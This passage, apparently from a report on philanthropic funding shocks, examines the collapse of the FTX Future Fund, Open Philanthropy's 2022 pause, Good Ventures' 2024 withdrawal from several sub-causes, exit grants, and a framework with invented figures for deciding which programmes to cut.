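*Shifting Administrative Intensity and Employee Composition* examined American public colleges from 1988 to 2012 and found that financial decline alone had little or no effect on staffing. Turbulence was associated with larger effects, which varied with how far finances had declined. This is a reason to prefer one planned cut to a series of unexpected ones, although the study measured staffing, not the quality of the colleges' work. Irene Rubin found in 1985 that President Reagan's cuts to American agencies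 did not improve the agencies' management over the next two or three years.

The effect on new ideas is harder to measure. *The Cesspool Syndrome*, an essay on declining organisations, argues that some employees protect their own positions at the organisation's expense, which hurts innovation. If so, a shrinking institute could lose its ability to take on new problems even if it kept a budget for them.

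### The sudden loss of the FTX Future Fund

Levine's managers could usually see a cut coming, but in November 2022 many AI safety groups lost a major funder within days. That funder, the Future Fund, was a charity financed by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud.

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million, and potentially $1 billion, by the end of the year. It made around $100 million in grants before it closed, according to *Future Fund*, a page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. That total covers several causes besides AI and doesn't separate money paid from money promised. The loss was very different for groups that were owed a grant than for groups that had only hoped for a share of the other $900 million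 the fund might have given.

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their letter, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

Recipients who had already been paid could also lose the money, because FTX's new managers were trying to recover funds for its creditors. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), summarising a Reuters report, describes university researchers who never got their money and others who tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that some recipients still feared being forced to repay.

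The threat of repayment can stop a charity from spending money it already has. For example, a hypothetical charity has spent $200,000 of a $600,000 grant. If it might have to return the whole grant, it can't safely spend the remaining $400,000, and it also has to find $200,000 to replace what it spent.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had no money invested in FTX, but many recipients of FTX funding now needed its help. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced a pause on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It would honour existing commitments, pay what was needed to avoid "costly disruptions to core grantees' work", and still consider urgent requests, including from FTX recipients. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, it opened an emergency application process for FTX recipients.

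The pause lasted until around the end of the year. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. Staff asked which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately to allow for diminishing returns. They then divided the list into tiers and estimated the cost of funding everything above each cutoff.

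About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted went to work that would clearly have passed its new bar. Another 30% went to work that would have passed only under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Its best guess was that 55% would have qualified overall, which implies that almost half went to work it would now turn down.

Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants partly because its donors' investments had lost value, but also because many more good projects were looking for money. It still expected its total spending in these areas to stay level or rise. It reported recommending over $650 million across all causes in 2022, far more than in any earlier year. An established group could therefore lose a grant even though its main funder's budget had not shrunk.

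Some readers questioned the response. One argued that the talented people and good ideas were all still there, so an extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. Another urged Open Philanthropy to spend much more for a year or so. A third, more sceptical reader thought some FTX projects had never been worth funding and suggested three-month exit grants to help people move on. These views are compatible, because a funder with savings can spend more during a shortage and still reject projects it would have accepted when money was plentiful.

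Later events support the argument for spending more. Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding has since grown so much that money was probably scarcer, and each dollar therefore worth more, in early 2023 than now. Nobody could be sure at the time that this would happen, and the recovery came too late for anyone who had already left the field.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal by choice

In June 2024, Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It would also, by default, stop expanding into new causes for the time being. It had plenty of money and planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere, so it was narrowing its work rather than cutting its budget.

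Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas. The best evidence comes from the forum discussion *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* and from recipients who answered the question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* later that year.

| Area | Evidence that funding stopped | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animal welfare | Statements by recipients | The Navigation Fund, a new foundation, until the end of 2026 |
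| Welfare of farmed shrimp and insects | Statements by recipients | The Navigation Fund for some groups; other projects still had gaps in late 2024 |
| Digital minds (the possible welfare of AI systems) | Statement by Open Philanthropy's chief executive | Some short-term money, then Good Ventures again from October 2025 |
| Community-building among school students | Statement by Leaf, an affected group | None that Leaf knew of in late 2024 |
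| Gene editing | One forum commenter | Unknown |

One commenter claimed that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund right-of-centre AI policy work, and another replied that this was false. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider "a wider range" of this work, which suggests there had been a restriction but not a complete ban.

The funder's official reason for withdrawing was that each new area took up a lot of its leaders' time and energy. In the discussion, its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as resources more limited than money. He also wasn't convinced that insect welfare was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he didn't want to be responsible for work he didn't believe in.

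Reputation was also a factor. Moskovitz worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was only about machines becoming conscious. But he objected when commenters reduced his reasons to "PR risk". He hoped other donors would fund the research.

Because donors have limited time, small, new areas are at a disadvantage even when they are good value. In an invented example, an established programme costs $50 million and takes 20 days of a donor's time each year, while a new one costs $2 million and takes 10 days. Closing the new programme would save only 4% of the money but a third of the time.

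Delegation doesn't fully solve this. One reader suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent organisation to make the unusual grants. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his staff told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. People blamed him for that support, although the grant had paid for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for the district attorney.

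### How well exit grants and replacement donors worked

Good Ventures phased out its support for the recipients it dropped. Good Ventures' *New York University* describes a $200,000 exit grant made in July 2024 for the university's Wild Animal Welfare Program. Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity that got about half its budget from Open Philanthropy, kept its existing $6 million grant, which ran until June 2026.

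The Navigation Fund then agreed to cover the affected animal welfare groups until the end of 2026. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, it would give Wild Animal Initiative about $1 million and support the university programme for 18 months at about $200,000 a year. The promise was not binding, and the fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to continue. Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80–90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, so it went from depending on one main donor to depending on another.

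Wild Animal Initiative started cutting spending long before its old grant ended. *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans* budgets $670,000 for grants to outside researchers in 2025, down from $2 million, and includes almost no hiring. The charity kept most of its staff but cut its grants by two-thirds, so researchers who had never dealt with Good Ventures bore much of the loss. An exit grant protects the organisation that receives it, but that organisation's grantees may be affected as soon as the exit is announced.

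Good Ventures had used exit grants before 2024. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $2.96 million in grants to Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, over two years from October 2023. Of this, $370,000 was an exit grant for work other than LessWrong and some exploratory projects.

Lightcone had also been building Lightspeed Grants, a system to help more donors give to unusual projects. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, said he stopped work on it largely because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for Lightcone's other work. The cut therefore weakened one way other donors might have filled such gaps. Moskovitz, who also wanted more donors in the field, said valuable time had been lost and accepted much of the responsibility.

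Lightcone remained short of money, and in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) appealed for about $2 million to get through the following year. In 2026 Lightcone launched Lightcone Commons using the same allocation method, with Moskovitz among the donors. This suggests he had become willing to support a system that could fund unusual work, as long as other donors shared the decisions and the responsibility, though he may simply have liked this version better.

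### Whether new work loses more

Both episodes affected new work most at first. In 2022, Open Philanthropy paused new commitments and protected its core recipients. In 2024, Good Ventures stopped expanding into new causes and left areas that were new by its standards. Open Philanthropy had made its first grant for wild animal welfare in 2019, and its staff were only exploring digital minds as a new area when Good Ventures declined to fund it, according to *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*.

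The claim that new problems lost more money overall is only an inference, because nobody has published a list of unpaid FTX grants sorted by the age of the problem. A new recipient may also be working on an old problem. Established work could lose funding too once Open Philanthropy replaced its pause with a ranking, because 30–60% of the funder's past grantmaking fell below the new bar.

The Long-Term Future Fund's decline, like Good Ventures' withdrawal, had more to do with limits on people's time than with a lack of money. The fund specialised in small, early projects, so new work probably suffered most. Its giving fell sharply in 2025, before BlueDot had started making grants, so that was probably the hardest year for individuals with new ideas. By 2026, BlueDot and other funders had more than replaced the lost funding.

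The fund closed in an orderly way in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest will start the successor fund. They also passed almost all applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' agreement, so people didn't have to start again. The successor has a new name because the managers thought donors should judge the new team on its own results.

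Public budgets have been less consistent. Britain's plans for its AI Security Institute left little room for new work until the October Budget. The US budget request for 2027 would cut NIST's older programmes and expand its testing centre.

Whether cuts fall on new or established programmes may depend on who makes the decision. A manager who has to find savings usually starts with money that hasn't been promised to anyone, which hurts newcomers. A politician or a new donor with strong priorities may prefer to cut old programmes to pay for a new one. There are too few cases to be confident about this.

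Private funding also became more varied after 2022, but not necessarily more secure. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching its founders' target rate of spending. Once it reaches that rate, any new area it funds will have to displace an old one, unless Coefficient Giving finds the money elsewhere.

### Choosing what to cut

A funder facing a temporary cut should consider how much it would cost to restart each programme. A simple estimate is:

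real saving = money saved now − (chance of wanting the work back × cost of restarting it)

Restarting can mean recruiting and training a new team, rebuilding secure systems, and running extra tests to connect new results to old ones. The figures below are invented.

| Programme | Saved now | Cost to restart | Chance of wanting it back | Real saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tests of frontier models | £1M | £0.8M | 90% | £0.28M |
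| Fellowships for new researchers | £1M | £0.1M | 90% | £0.91M |
| An outdated coding test | £1M | £0.8M | 5% | £0.96M |
| A pilot on a new risk | £0.2M | £0.15M | 50% | £0.125M |

Pausing the frontier tests would save £1 million at first, but the funder would probably have to spend most of that to restart them. The outdated test would cost just as much to restart, but hardly anyone will want it back, so it is a much better cut. The funder still has to compare these savings with the good each programme would have done in the meantime. For example, skipping a year of fellowships costs little money, but some applicants may never come back. If the frontier tests are paused, companies may withdraw some models before testing resumes.

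One objection to cutting whatever is cheapest to restart is that it favours existing programmes. A programme with trained staff, special equipment and ten years of results will always be expensive to restart, while a problem that nobody has started work on has no restart cost, so the funder will always cut new problems. Managers could even protect a weak programme by making it harder to rebuild.

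A comparison between cutting an established programme and delaying a new one should include the losses from starting late. During a one-year delay, the best candidate to lead a pilot may take another job, or a risk may arrive before anyone has studied it. Someone outside the established programme should also estimate the chance that funders will want it back after cutting it, because its own manager will nearly always put that chance close to 100%.

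What to cut also depends on whether the shortfall is temporary. If the money isn't coming back, the funder won't restart any programmes, so it can ignore restart costs and compare old and new work on marginal value. That comparison can favour a neglected new problem even when the budget is small. Levine noticed that people in a shrinking organisation often refuse at first to believe that the cut is real or permanent. A funder that makes the same mistake will spend its remaining money keeping programmes ready for a recovery that won't happen.

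The way a funder withdraws can matter as much as which areas it drops. It should publish a list of those areas so other donors know where the gaps are, and offer to pass on applications, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. An exit grant should last until the recipient has had a fair chance to apply elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, so a group that lost its main donor in August might have to wait about a year for the next round, and a three-month exit grant would run out long before then. Lightcone Commons plans a round roughly every three months, which would make shorter exit grants more reasonable.

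In the £6 million example, extending exit grants from six months to a year would cost another £3 million over four years, leaving less for pilots and other work. A funder can justify the extra cost when its own support encouraged a group to grow and few other donors know the field. The case is much weaker when the group already has several donors, or when the funder is leaving because the work has failed.
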